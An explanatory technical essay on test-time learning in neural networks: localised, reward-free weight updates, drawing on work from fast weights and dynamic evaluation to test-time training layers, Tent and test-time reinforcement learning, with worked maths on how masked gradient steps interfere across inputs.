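# Test-time learning without reward: updating only the parts of a neural network relevant to an input

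## Learning from an input while answering it

Test-time learning means changing a neural network's weights while the network is in use, in response to the inputs it receives. Engineers usually train a network once, freeze it, and run the same frozen network for every user. The design considered here changes only the parts of the network that matter for the current input, and it bases those changes on the error in predicting or reconstructing that input, not on a score for good behaviour. Researchers have built each piece of this design separately, some as early as the 1980s, but the combination is still a design idea with no established method or literature of its own.

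### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs numbers. The weights are the multipliers on the connections between layers, and a large language model has billions of them. Nearly everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave completely differently. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's weights as a compressed store of what is on the internet.

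A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) used a common loss, the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, summed over all the examples. For a language model, the usual loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network might have one weight and output that weight times the input. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the desired output is 9, the squared error is also 9. The slope is −18, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a learning rate of 0.01,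 which sets the step size, one step takes the weight from 2 to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the squared error to about 6.05. Real training repeats this millions of times across billions of weights. It finds the slopes in two passes, which Hinton and Plaut describe in much the form that engineers still use. A forward pass computes the output, then a backward pass works down from the top layer to compute the slope for each weight.

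A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so anything new reaches it through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. Once it is cleared, the model retains nothing from those documents. *Adaptation, Fine-Tuning, and Test-Time Training*, a 2025 lecture by Hübotter and Krause, describes current practice as fine-tuning a model for some purpose and then keeping it static, although the model also learns from its context, but only over very short horizons.

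The window also takes up memory. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 7B, an older open model, Hübotter and Krause put the weights at 14 gigabytes. The cache takes 1.1 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, 17.2 gigabytes for 32,768 tokens and 52.4 gigabytes for 100,000. The weights stay the same size however much text the model learns from, which is a large part of their appeal as a place to store new information.

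### Three conditions

Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 150-page appeal court opinion and asks why the court rejected one of the defences. An ordinary model reads the opinion in its context window and answers, while a model that learns at test time first trains briefly on the opinion.

Test-time learning requires that a network's weights change during use. This excludes prompting, including systems that fetch documents and paste them into the prompt. It also excludes fine-tuning a model on a law firm's opinions from last year and then freezing it, because all of that learning happens before the lawyer's question arrives. Linear attention is harder to classify. It is a variant of the mechanism that most language models use to look back over their text, but it needs less computation. It keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and adds to it with every token. Hübotter and Krause show that these additions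 amount to gradient descent on a reconstruction loss, so whether to call the table a memory or a set of weights is partly a matter of convention. Weights that change while the network processes an input are usually called fast weights, and those fixed by earlier training are called slow weights.

The second condition confines the change to the parts that matter for the input. A localised update is a weight change restricted to a chosen subset of the network, and the update mask is the list of weights that may change in a given step. Updating every weight fails this condition outright. A subset that the designers pick once and use for every input meets it only halfway, because the same weights would then move for the court opinion and for a bread recipe. What the lawyer's model should do, ideally, is shift whatever it uses for contracts and this court's vocabulary and leave its French grammar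 alone. (Whether a network has parts that separate so neatly is doubtful.)

The third condition excludes reward, a score given to a model's output or action that training then tries to raise. The design instead uses a self-supervised loss, a measure of error computed from the input alone, such as how badly the model predicts the opinion's next word. So neither the lawyer's thumbs-up nor a grade from a second model can drive the update. The condition also excludes a test-time reinforcement learning method that Hübotter and Krause present in the same lecture, in which a model selects practice problems similar to the one it faces, attempts them, and trains on scores of its attempts. The design avoids reward in the hope that the system stays non-agentic, meaning that it does not select outputs for their effects on the world.

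The method in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. When a model has low confidence on an input, it generates a similar practice example with an answer and is then trained on that example with an ordinary loss. The calculation includes no explicit score, but the paper describes the process as favouring responses with a high "self-reward", an implicit preference for answers in which the model is already confident. On a strict reading, the method fails the third condition anyway, because the model generates the training data and the loss depends on more than the input. The models are also agents that choose which software tools to call, so leaving an explicit reward out of the update rule does not make the whole system non-agentic.

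### One cycle, step by step

When the opinion arrives, the system cuts it into segments. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Ben Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues used segments of five words, or twenty characters for models that predict text character by character. Short segments require frequent updates that must run one after another, which wastes hardware built for parallel work. For that reason, Hübotter and Andreas Krause discuss chunks of around 4,000 tokens.

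For each segment, the model assigns probabilities to the next token and computes a loss by comparing them with the token that actually follows. The parties' names and the contract's own definitions add much more to the loss than stock phrases such as "for the foregoing reasons". Unfamiliar passages therefore tend to account for most of the weight change. Sun and Li's group likewise observe that their fast weights retain the inputs that produce large gradients.

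Next the system needs a mask. The designers can fix it in advance, or a rule can work it out from the input, for instance by keeping only the weights with the steepest slopes. A rule of that sort has to compute the gradient first and then throw most of it away. With the mask in hand, the step itself is one line:

θ′ = θ − η · m ⊙ ∇ℓ(θ; x)

θ stands for the current weights, x for the input, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate. The mask m is a list of ones and zeros, and the symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Wherever m holds a zero, the weight stays where it was. One step may be too little. In the experiments of Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, an image classifier took ten steps on each new image, at a learning rate of 0.001.

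The model then answers using θ′. The step lowered the model's error in predicting the text of the opinion, but that does not guarantee a better answer to the lawyer's question about a defence.

After answering, the system can discard θ′, so that the next user, with the bread recipe, gets the original network. The standard version of the image classifier does this. The system can also keep θ′ and start the next update from it. Sun and Wang's group tried this too, with a single step per image, and recommend it when successive inputs come from the same source or from one that changes smoothly. Krause and colleagues keep their updates but include in each one a small pull back towards the originally trained weights, so the effect of any one segment fades exponentially as later segments come in.

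### Where the parts come from

The fast weight is the oldest of the ingredients. Hinton and Plaut gave every connection in a network two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero, and used their sum as the connection's weight. They taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary patterns, then five new pairings that partly spoiled the old ones, and then retrained it on some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the old pairings they left out improved nearly as much as the ones they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only ten, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. Hinton and Plaut attributed this to each pairing being spread over many connections, so that retraining on a few pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. This effect helped restore the old pairings, but it is a problem for anyone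 who wants an update to affect only one topic.

Jürgen Schmidhuber put the slow and fast weights in separate networks. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), a slow network receives the input and outputs weight changes for a fast network, which serves as short-term memory. His example is a driver who parks in one of three slots and later has to find the car. When the slow network receives the signal for a slot, it strengthens one link in the fast network, and a later query to the fast network retrieves the right slot. The system learned this within 6,000 time steps, with random distracting inputs throughout. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) presents the same scheme as an alternative to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in the activity of their units. He notes there that a single weight may be enough to store a piece of temporal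 information. In both Schmidhuber's car experiment and Hinton and Plaut's simulation, the experimenters supplied the desired outputs, so neither was self-supervised.

Local learning came from statistics, and "local" refers to the data. Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik proposed in 1992 that, for each new input, a system should find the most similar training examples, fit a model to them, and use it to answer. The method worked well on character recognition but ran slowly because every query required its own training run. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, 1997) cites Bottou and Vapnik for the broader claim that localising a global learning method often improves it. The approach follows Vapnik's maxim, which Hübotter and Krause quote to their students, that one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one. Acikgoz and colleagues trace present-day test-time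 training back to this work on local learning.

Language modelling researchers independently developed a similar method, dynamic evaluation, which Krause and colleagues credit to Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), *Recurrent neural network based language model*. The model predicts a piece of text, then takes a gradient step on that piece before predicting the next. This is meant to exploit repetition in text, since a name that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. Each update comes after the prediction it is based on, so only later predictions can benefit. Krause and colleagues also built a sparse variant that leaves the original network of 46 million weights unchanged and trains a small added matrix of 250,000 weights. It kept about two-thirds of the improvement that came from updating everything. However, the added matrix acts on an arbitrary set of units that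 does not depend on the text.

A follow-up, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), applied the technique to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The technique didn't catch on in deployed products. The undated essay *Dynamic Evaluation* attributes this to a preference for models that are simple to deploy, proprietary cloud services, and an emphasis on throughput over quality. That seems plausible, since a provider has far less to keep track of when it serves everyone the same frozen network than when the network differs for each user.

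The name "test-time training" comes from Sun and Wang's image classifier. Their network has shared lower layers and two branches on top, one that identifies the object in the picture and one that predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A test image has no label, but the system can rotate it by a known angle and use the prediction error to update only the shared layers. Because it never receives the correct label, the system has to learn before it answers, whereas dynamic evaluation learns afterwards. The designers chose where to divide the network before testing.

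Five years later, Sun and Li's group built the procedure into the network itself. In their layers, the memory of the text so far is a small model with its own weights, and processing each token includes a gradient step on those weights. Learning therefore happens in two nested loops. The inner loop updates weights during use, and the outer loop is the earlier training that shapes those updates. In their design, the outer loop also learns what the inner loop is trained to reconstruct.

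Acikgoz and colleagues run nearly the whole cycle on a language model. Their algorithm compares the model's scores for its best and second-best candidate actions and trains only if the gap is small. It trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen, and resets the adapter to its starting values after the answer. The algorithm selects which requests to train on, but it doesn't identify which of the network's weights are relevant to each request.

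## Training signals that need no reward

The lawyer's model learned by predicting the next word of the court opinion. Other systems learn by predicting how a picture was rotated, by filling in missing parts of a recording, or from the confidence of their own predictions. These signals can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so they don't measure whether the answer the user gets is correct.

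### Predicting the text

For a text of T tokens, the next-token loss is

ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at one in a thousand adds 6.9. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of this loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

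The loss requires only text and a model that outputs probabilities, so it works on any existing language model without changes to the earlier training. But a user's text usually contains the question and not the answer, so a model might get better at predicting how patients describe their symptoms without getting better at answering medical questions.

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called TLM, which trains a model to lower its perplexity on the questions without using any answers. TLM updates only a low-rank adapter. It skips questions with a perplexity below about 20 and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity, because training on the lowest-perplexity questions sometimes hurt performance in preliminary trials.

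The score of Llama 3 8B, an open model, rose from 0.127 to 0.237 on medical questions and from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 76.1% to 80.7%. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialised domains, but in their own results Llama 2 13B gained only about 16% on finance. The domain scores measure overlap in wording with a reference answer, so a model can score higher by matching that wording more closely without getting more facts right.

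Most of these figures come from training on all of a domain's test questions before answering any of them. When the system answered questions as they came and updated once every 100, the medical score reached only 0.134, barely above the untrained model's. The agriculture score, however, was higher than when the system trained on all the questions first. The lawyer with a single opinion is closer to the second situation, and arguably worse off.

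### When a step on a substitute loss helps

Write ℓₛ for the substitute loss and ℓₘ for the main loss, meaning the error on the task that the user cares about. The system cannot compute ℓₘ, because that would take the correct answer. A gradient step on ℓₛ moves the weights by −η∇ℓₛ. Over a distance short enough to treat the main loss as a straight slope, the step changes it by

Δℓₘ ≈ −η ∇ℓₘ · ∇ℓₛ

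The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The main loss falls if the sum is positive and rises if it is negative.

Suppose a network has two weights, a main gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. If the substitute gradient is (1, 2), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the main loss falls by about 0.4. If the substitute gradient is (1, −3), the dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, and the main loss rises by about 0.1. In the second case the substitute loss ℓₛ still falls by about 1, so an engineer watching only ℓₛ would think the step had gone well.

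An update mask can reverse the outcome. In the bad case, if the mask lets only the first weight change, the dot product is 2 and the main loss falls by 0.2. If it lets only the second weight change, the dot product is −3 and the main loss rises by 0.3. Whether a mask helps or hurts therefore depends on which weights it lets change, and choosing the right ones with this formula would again require the main gradient.

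Sun and Wang's group, who trained an image classifier on rotated test images, prove that one step on the substitute loss strictly lowers the main loss on the same input under certain assumptions. They assume that the main loss is differentiable, convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and β-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. They also assume that the gradients of the two losses each have length at most G and that their dot product exceeds some positive number ε. The proof uses a learning rate of ε/(βG²).

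To first order, the step lowers the main loss by more than ηε. Curvature can reduce this gain by at most βη²G²/2, which is exactly half of ηε at the stated learning rate, so the loss still falls. The argument does not assume convexity, which matters because the losses of deep networks are not convex. In practice, however, nobody can check the dot product during use. In the paper's two-layer example, one step can bring the main loss to zero, but only at a learning rate that depends on the unknown label.

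Researchers with labelled test data can check the dot product of the two gradients afterwards. Sun and Wang's group did this on 75 sets of corrupted images, covering 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The dot product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy, or 0.89 when the system kept its updates from one image to the next. Hu and colleagues computed the dot product between question and answer gradients for 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs, and it was zero or higher for 98.75% of the batches. This is encouraging for a whole domain but weaker evidence about a single question, since an average over 50 pairs can easily hide several with the wrong sign.

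### Rotated images and masked recordings

For rotation, the system turns image x by an angle r and computes

ℓₛ(x) = −log p(r | x turned by r)

The branch that predicts the angle has to train alongside the classifier from the beginning, so engineers cannot simply attach it to a finished network. The method also needs pictures with a recognisable right way up. On a set of video frames, the updates raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left airplanes at 70.2%. Sun and Wang's group found black margins on two sides of most airplane frames. A network can predict the rotation from these margins alone, which makes the task so easy that it produces almost no gradient. When an airplane appears against open sky, even a person often cannot tell whether someone has rotated the picture. If the task is impossible, the gradient it produces has little to do with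 airplanes.

Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues brought it to test-time training on images in 2022. Behera, Easow and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement*, applied it to noisy speech. Their network works on a spectrogram, a grid S that holds the strength of the sound at each of T moments and K frequencies. They blank out random patches, and the network outputs a full grid Ŝ:

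ℓₛ = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ (log |S[t,k]| − log |Ŝ[t,k]|)²

The target here is the noisy recording, so a perfect reconstruction would include the noise that the main task is supposed to remove. Behera and colleagues also tried a task closer to the main one. They added more noise to the recording and trained the network to recover the original noisy recording.

On clean speech mixed with background noise, updating on the current clip and the four before it raised a standard quality score from 2.956 to 3.034 with masking and from 2.981 to 3.145 with added real-world noise. On real recordings, overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5 barely changed, going from 2.980 to 2.979 with masking and from 3.007 to 3.013 with added noise. The researchers had chosen by experiment a learning rate a hundred times smaller for real recordings, so the weights hardly moved. Both added-noise versions still beat the ordinary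 network on these recordings, but nearly all of that advantage came from training on two tasks at once, before any test-time update.

### Recovering a value from a key

Rotation and masking are tasks that people chose because they seemed related to the real one. In the test-time training layers of Sun and Li's group, the outer loop shapes the task instead. Two matrices, θ_K and θ_V, convert the layer's representation of a token, xₜ, into a key and a value, and the layer's small inner model f, with weights W, has to produce the value when given the key:

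ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖²

The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference. After the update, a third matrix θ_Q converts the token into a query, and the layer outputs f(θ_Q xₜ; Wₜ). In the court opinion, a key might stand for "the respondent" and its value for the company's name, although learned codes rarely have such clear meanings.

If f is a single matrix W, the key k has length 1 and the learning rate is ½, one gradient step changes W to W − (Wk − v)kᵀ. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so one step stores the pair. The same step also shifts the output for every other key that is not orthogonal to k. Since W has a fixed size, storing more pairs must eventually change the outputs for earlier keys. In practice, Sun and Li's group found that a step reduces this loss but does not bring it to zero.

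The result depends on which weights the system uses to compute the gradient. If it computes every gradient at the starting weights, with W at zero, each step adds vkᵀ regardless of what the matrix already holds, and the layer becomes identical to linear attention. Recomputing the gradient from the current weights every 16 tokens lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35 in a model with 125 million weights, the largest single improvement in the group's step-by-step comparison.

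The outer loop trains the three matrices on ordinary next-token prediction. It differentiates through the inner updates, taking gradients of gradients, so it favours keys and values whose inner updates help predict later text. This nearly builds in the alignment that rotation achieves only on some pictures. With these layers, perplexity kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. However, engineers have to train the whole network with the layers in place. The largest network in the comparison had 1.3 billion weights, and the version whose small model is a two-layer network still ran slowly. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) describes a later use of the same layers.

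### Confidence, and how it collapses

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, objected to substitute tasks altogether. Nobody wants the rotation angle, and too much progress on predicting it can damage the classifier. They proposed training on the classifier's own predictions, by lowering their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. For two classes at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is 0. Confident predictions are more often correct on the whole, and damage to an image tends to raise both entropy and error, so entropy gives a rough indication of error without labels.

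Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale. For each batch of test images, it recomputes the mean and spread of every feature, then takes one gradient step on the feature's scale and shift, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. On heavily corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, error fell from 40.8% to 14.3%, compared with 17.5% for training on rotation. Recomputing the means and spreads alone reduced error to 17.3%, so minimising entropy accounts for only three points of the improvement.

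A classifier that answers "cat" with total certainty for every picture has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Wang and colleagues recognized that entropy can be minimized trivially on a single image by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. They therefore trained on batches of images that share the same adjustable weights, which makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. *REALM* (2023) reports that with one image per batch, Tent eventually gives every image the same class. Tent can also fail less dramatically. When Wang and colleagues applied a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

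*ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts behind the collapse. A network can inflate its raw scores. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the leading class's probability from 73% to 88% without changing the order. The network can also push the scores for every image towards one dominant class. *RDumb* (2023) gives an example with a linear model in which entropy minimisation first improves accuracy and then ruins it, so early gains don't rule out collapse. It also reports that in a real image network, the adapted weights kept growing long after accuracy had collapsed. The usual fix is to leave the most uncertain images out of the update. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces collapse to a bias towards certain classes and points out that uncertain images are not always the harmful ones.

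Tent also worked badly on language models, at least in the one comparison that Hu and colleagues ran between it and their own method. It cut Llama 3 8B's geography score from 0.245 to 0.078 and its finance score from 0.233 to 0.037, but barely changed its arithmetic score. A model can less easily lower the next-token loss by predicting the same word everywhere, because the text supplies the target.

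### Distilling a prompt into the weights

Context distillation uses what a model can already do with a text in its prompt. A frozen copy of the model, with weights θ₀, reads the text c and answers a question q. A second copy sees only the question and trains to give the same probabilities to every possible answer y:

ℓ(θ) = Σ_y p(y | c, q; θ₀) log [ p(y | c, q; θ₀) / p(y | q; θ) ]

The loss is zero when the two copies agree completely. There are too many possible answers to list, so a system would compare the copies token by token or train the second on answers sampled from the first.

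For the court opinion, the frozen copy would answer a few hundred questions with the opinion in its context, and the second copy would learn to give the same answers without it. This is closer to the lawyer's task than predicting the opinion's next word. But the method needs a supply of questions, and the second copy may not learn parts of the opinion that no question covers. It would also learn the frozen copy's mistakes, such as a misreading of the holding.

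### Where reward begins

For the next-token, rotation, masking, added-noise and key-value losses, the input determines the target regardless of what the model outputs. When the model predicts the next word of the opinion, for example, the target is the word that appears in the text, even if the model was confident in a different one. These five losses therefore meet the no-reward condition. Difficulties start when the target comes from the model's own answers.

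*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains on reward without using labels. The system samples 64 answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. It gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches and 0 to the rest, then adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

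Surprisingly, rewarding agreement with the majority vote works even on problems the model usually gets wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight samples come out as 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The vote wrongly picks 3, but the 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 still correctly get a reward of 0. Early in training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. But most of those correct rewards must have been zeros, and on the other 63% of problems, every reward of 1 went to a wrong answer.

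*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward and gains votes in each round, and uses an external tool to check the consensus. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still lacked a formal account of when to trust such votes. Test-time reinforcement learning fails the no-reward condition even when every vote is right, because the update raises a score given to the model's answers.

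*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL then trains an adapter on the self-edit with the ordinary next-token loss. This inner update resembles context distillation, since the model writes the training text with the passage in view and later answers questions without it.

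The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to test the updated model on questions about the passage and reward self-edits that led to better answers. This training raised accuracy on questions answered without the passage from 33.5% to 47.0%. On eight visual puzzles that the researchers had selected as solvable, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. The inner update uses no reward itself, but it learns from text that reward has shaped. The layers from Sun and Li's group also have an outer loop, but it needs only next-token prediction.

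Zweiger and colleagues found standard reinforcement learning algorithms unstable and switched to something that looks like ordinary supervised training. The model writes several self-edits, the system keeps those that worked, and the model trains on the ones it kept. They show that this is reinforcement learning all the same. For M samples yⱼ with rewards rⱼ of 0 or 1, the estimated gradient of the expected reward is

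(1/M) Σⱼ rⱼ ∇ log p(yⱼ | x; θ)

Samples with a reward of 0 drop out of the sum, leaving the usual training gradient on the other samples, apart from a constant factor. A filter on the model's outputs is therefore a reward, even if it isn't labelled as one in the code. Older self-training methods use such a filter when they keep only the reasoning that leads to the majority answer.

With no filter, every rⱼ is 1, and the average of ∇ log p over the model's own samples is exactly zero because probabilities add up to one. A model that trains on its own unselected answers to the same prompt therefore learns nothing on average from the first step. Any systematic improvement has to come from selecting answers or from training on a different prompt than the one that produced them. Context distillation uses a different prompt. It needs no reward because it doesn't score answers, but it doesn't meet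 the stricter requirement that the loss come from the input alone, since a copy of the model supplies the targets.

On a strict reading, Tent fails the no-reward condition, even though it minimises prediction entropy H and uses no explicit score. The gradient of −H is Σ_c log p_c ∇p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and the gradient of an expected reward is Σ_c r_c ∇p_c. The two are the same if the reward r_c for choosing class c is log p_c, so each step of Tent is a reinforcement learning step that favours classes to which the classifier already assigns high probability.

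## What one gradient step changes

Next-token prediction, rotation prediction and entropy minimisation all update the network with a gradient step. Even without a mask, this step is partly local, because a weight changes only if the activation it receives is nonzero and a change in its output would change the loss. But the changed weights also affect how the network handles other inputs. A mask can change which of those inputs are affected without eliminating the side effect.

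### Output error times input

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If the loss is half the squared error between the output Wx and a target y, the gradient is

∇ℓ = (Wx − y)xᵀ

The weight in row i and column j connects input j to output i. Its gradient is the error of output i times the value of input j, so if either is zero, the weight doesn't change.

Deeper layers follow the same rule, with the backward pass supplying an error for each unit. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's sum for some word of the court opinion is −0.3, changing a weight slightly leaves the output at zero, so the weights leading into the unit have a slope of zero and don't change. The weights leading out of it don't change either, because their input is zero. Ren (2025) mentions in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*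 that engineers also use smoothed versions of ReLU to stabilise training. Those units rarely output exactly zero, so their weights get a small update instead of none.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) writes the gradient of a layer's weights for one example as δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ its error. This matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of u. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, but 20,000 numbers determine the whole update. The update still changes all 100 million weights if no entry of u or δ is zero. Even then, the layer's output changes only along the direction δ, and only for inputs whose dot product with u is not zero.

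Each token in a text contributes one such table, and the tables are added together. According to *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024), the rank of the sum cannot exceed the rank of the layer's inputs or the rank of the errors. A segment of five tokens therefore gives an update of rank five at most. A chunk of 4,000 tokens could reach rank 4,000, and Llama 7B has a hidden dimension of only 4,096, according to Hübotter and Krause. An update of that rank would leave hardly any directions in which another input would be unaffected.

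### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The input is x = (1, 0, 1) and the target is (2, 0). The layer outputs (1, 0), so the first output is too low by 1 and the second is correct. The gradient has rows (−1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 0). A step of size 0.25 makes the first row of W (1.25, 0, 0.25). This changes two of the six weights and raises the first output from 1 to 1.5, halfway to its target.

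Now suppose a mask allows only the third weight of the first row to change. At the same step size, the output would reach only 1.25, so the engineer doubles the step to 0.5. The first row becomes (1, 0, 0.5), and the output on x is again 1.5. The second output never changes in either version. The first output changes as follows:

| Input | Before | No mask, step 0.25 | One weight, step 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
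| (1, 0, 1), the training input | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The masked step leaves the output for (1, 1, 0) unchanged but doubles the shift on (0, 0, 1) from 0.25 to 0.5. The mask only moves the interference, and no other mask could remove it from this layer. The training input equals (1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1), and because the layer is linear, the shifts in its outputs follow the same sum. A shift of 0.5 on the training input therefore requires a shift on at least one of the other three inputs. The shifts are 0.25 − 0 + 0.25 without the mask and 0 − 0 + 0.5 with it.

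Whether the mask is worth using depends on which inputs come up later. Suppose all inputs consist of zeros and ones, and that the first entry is 1 in 90% of later inputs and the third in 5%. The mask then reduces the average shift from about 0.24 to 0.025. If the percentages are swapped, the mask raises the average from 0.24 to 0.45. For the lawyer's model, this favors storing the opinion in weights that respond to the respondent's name, which few other texts contain, rather than in weights that respond to ordinary legal phrases. A practical selection rule would have to choose such weights without using the later inputs.

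A network with a hidden layer can avoid the trade-off if it has the right unit. Suppose a ReLU unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1). It outputs 1 on the training input and 0 on the other three inputs in the table. If the mask allows only the weight from this unit to the first output to change, and that weight starts at zero, one step of 0.5 raises the output on x to 1.5 and doesn't change the output on the other three. This requires a unit that responds to the right combination and to little else, but trained networks often use the same units for several concepts, which researchers call superposition.

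### The effect on another input

In any network, a step on input x shifts an output f on another input x′ by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η Σᵢ mᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ · ∂ℓ(x)/∂θᵢ

The sum runs over all the weights, and mᵢ is 1 if the mask allows weight i to change and 0 if not. The same kind of dot product determines whether a step on a substitute loss lowers the main loss, except that here one gradient is for a different input. A weight contributes only if the step moved it and the output on x′ depends on it. In the unmasked example, the output on (1, 1, 0) depends on only one of the two weights that moved, and the formula gives −0.25 × 1 × (−1) = 0.25.

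If the network has a single output, the loss gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that output, times ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ. Taking that slope outside the sum leaves

K(x′, x) = Σᵢ mᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ

With no mask, K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much two inputs rely on the same weights in the same way. For a linear layer, it is the dot product of the two inputs. Linear attention works on the same principle. Hübotter and Krause show that a query retrieves all stored values at once, each in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the query.

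A mask can create interference where there was none, because the terms it deletes from K can cancel the terms it keeps. For example, take a linear output with two weights, and let x = (1, 1) and x′ = (1, −1). The two terms are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so an unmasked step on x doesn't change the output at x′. If only the first weight may change, the −1 is deleted, and the output at x′ changes as much as the output at x.

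Adapters change the kernel differently. A low-rank adapter adds a product BA to the frozen weights, where A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B expands them again. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the first step changes only B, and interference depends on how much two inputs overlap after A has compressed them. If r is 16, two inputs of length 1 with no overlap before compression typically have an overlap of about 0.25 afterwards, positive or negative. This distortion shrinks as r grows. An adapter trains far fewer weights than a full update, but it can affect inputs that a full update would not. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the adapter's kernel stays within a bounded distance of the full one, which helps explain why adapters work well.

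For classifiers, Ren writes the change in log-probabilities on x′ as −η times a product of three factors, 𝒜𝒦𝒢. The factor 𝒢 is the gap between the predicted probabilities on x and the correct answer, and 𝒦 is the kernel. The factor 𝒜 recentres the result according to the current prediction on x′, so that the probabilities there still add up to one. Ren trained a network on handwritten digits and took one step on a picture of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effect visible. The step also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed the predictions for a picture of a 0.

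The spillover in that case was a mistake, but generalisation works through the same sum. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of teaching a model a new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The answer to "Who is the UK PM?" should also change, but the answer about which team Messi plays for should not. A large kernel value is therefore useful between the two prime minister questions but harmful between either of them and the Messi question. Both kinds of value enter the formula in the same way, so a mask that only minimised interference would also stop the lawyer's model from applying the opinion to a paraphrased question.

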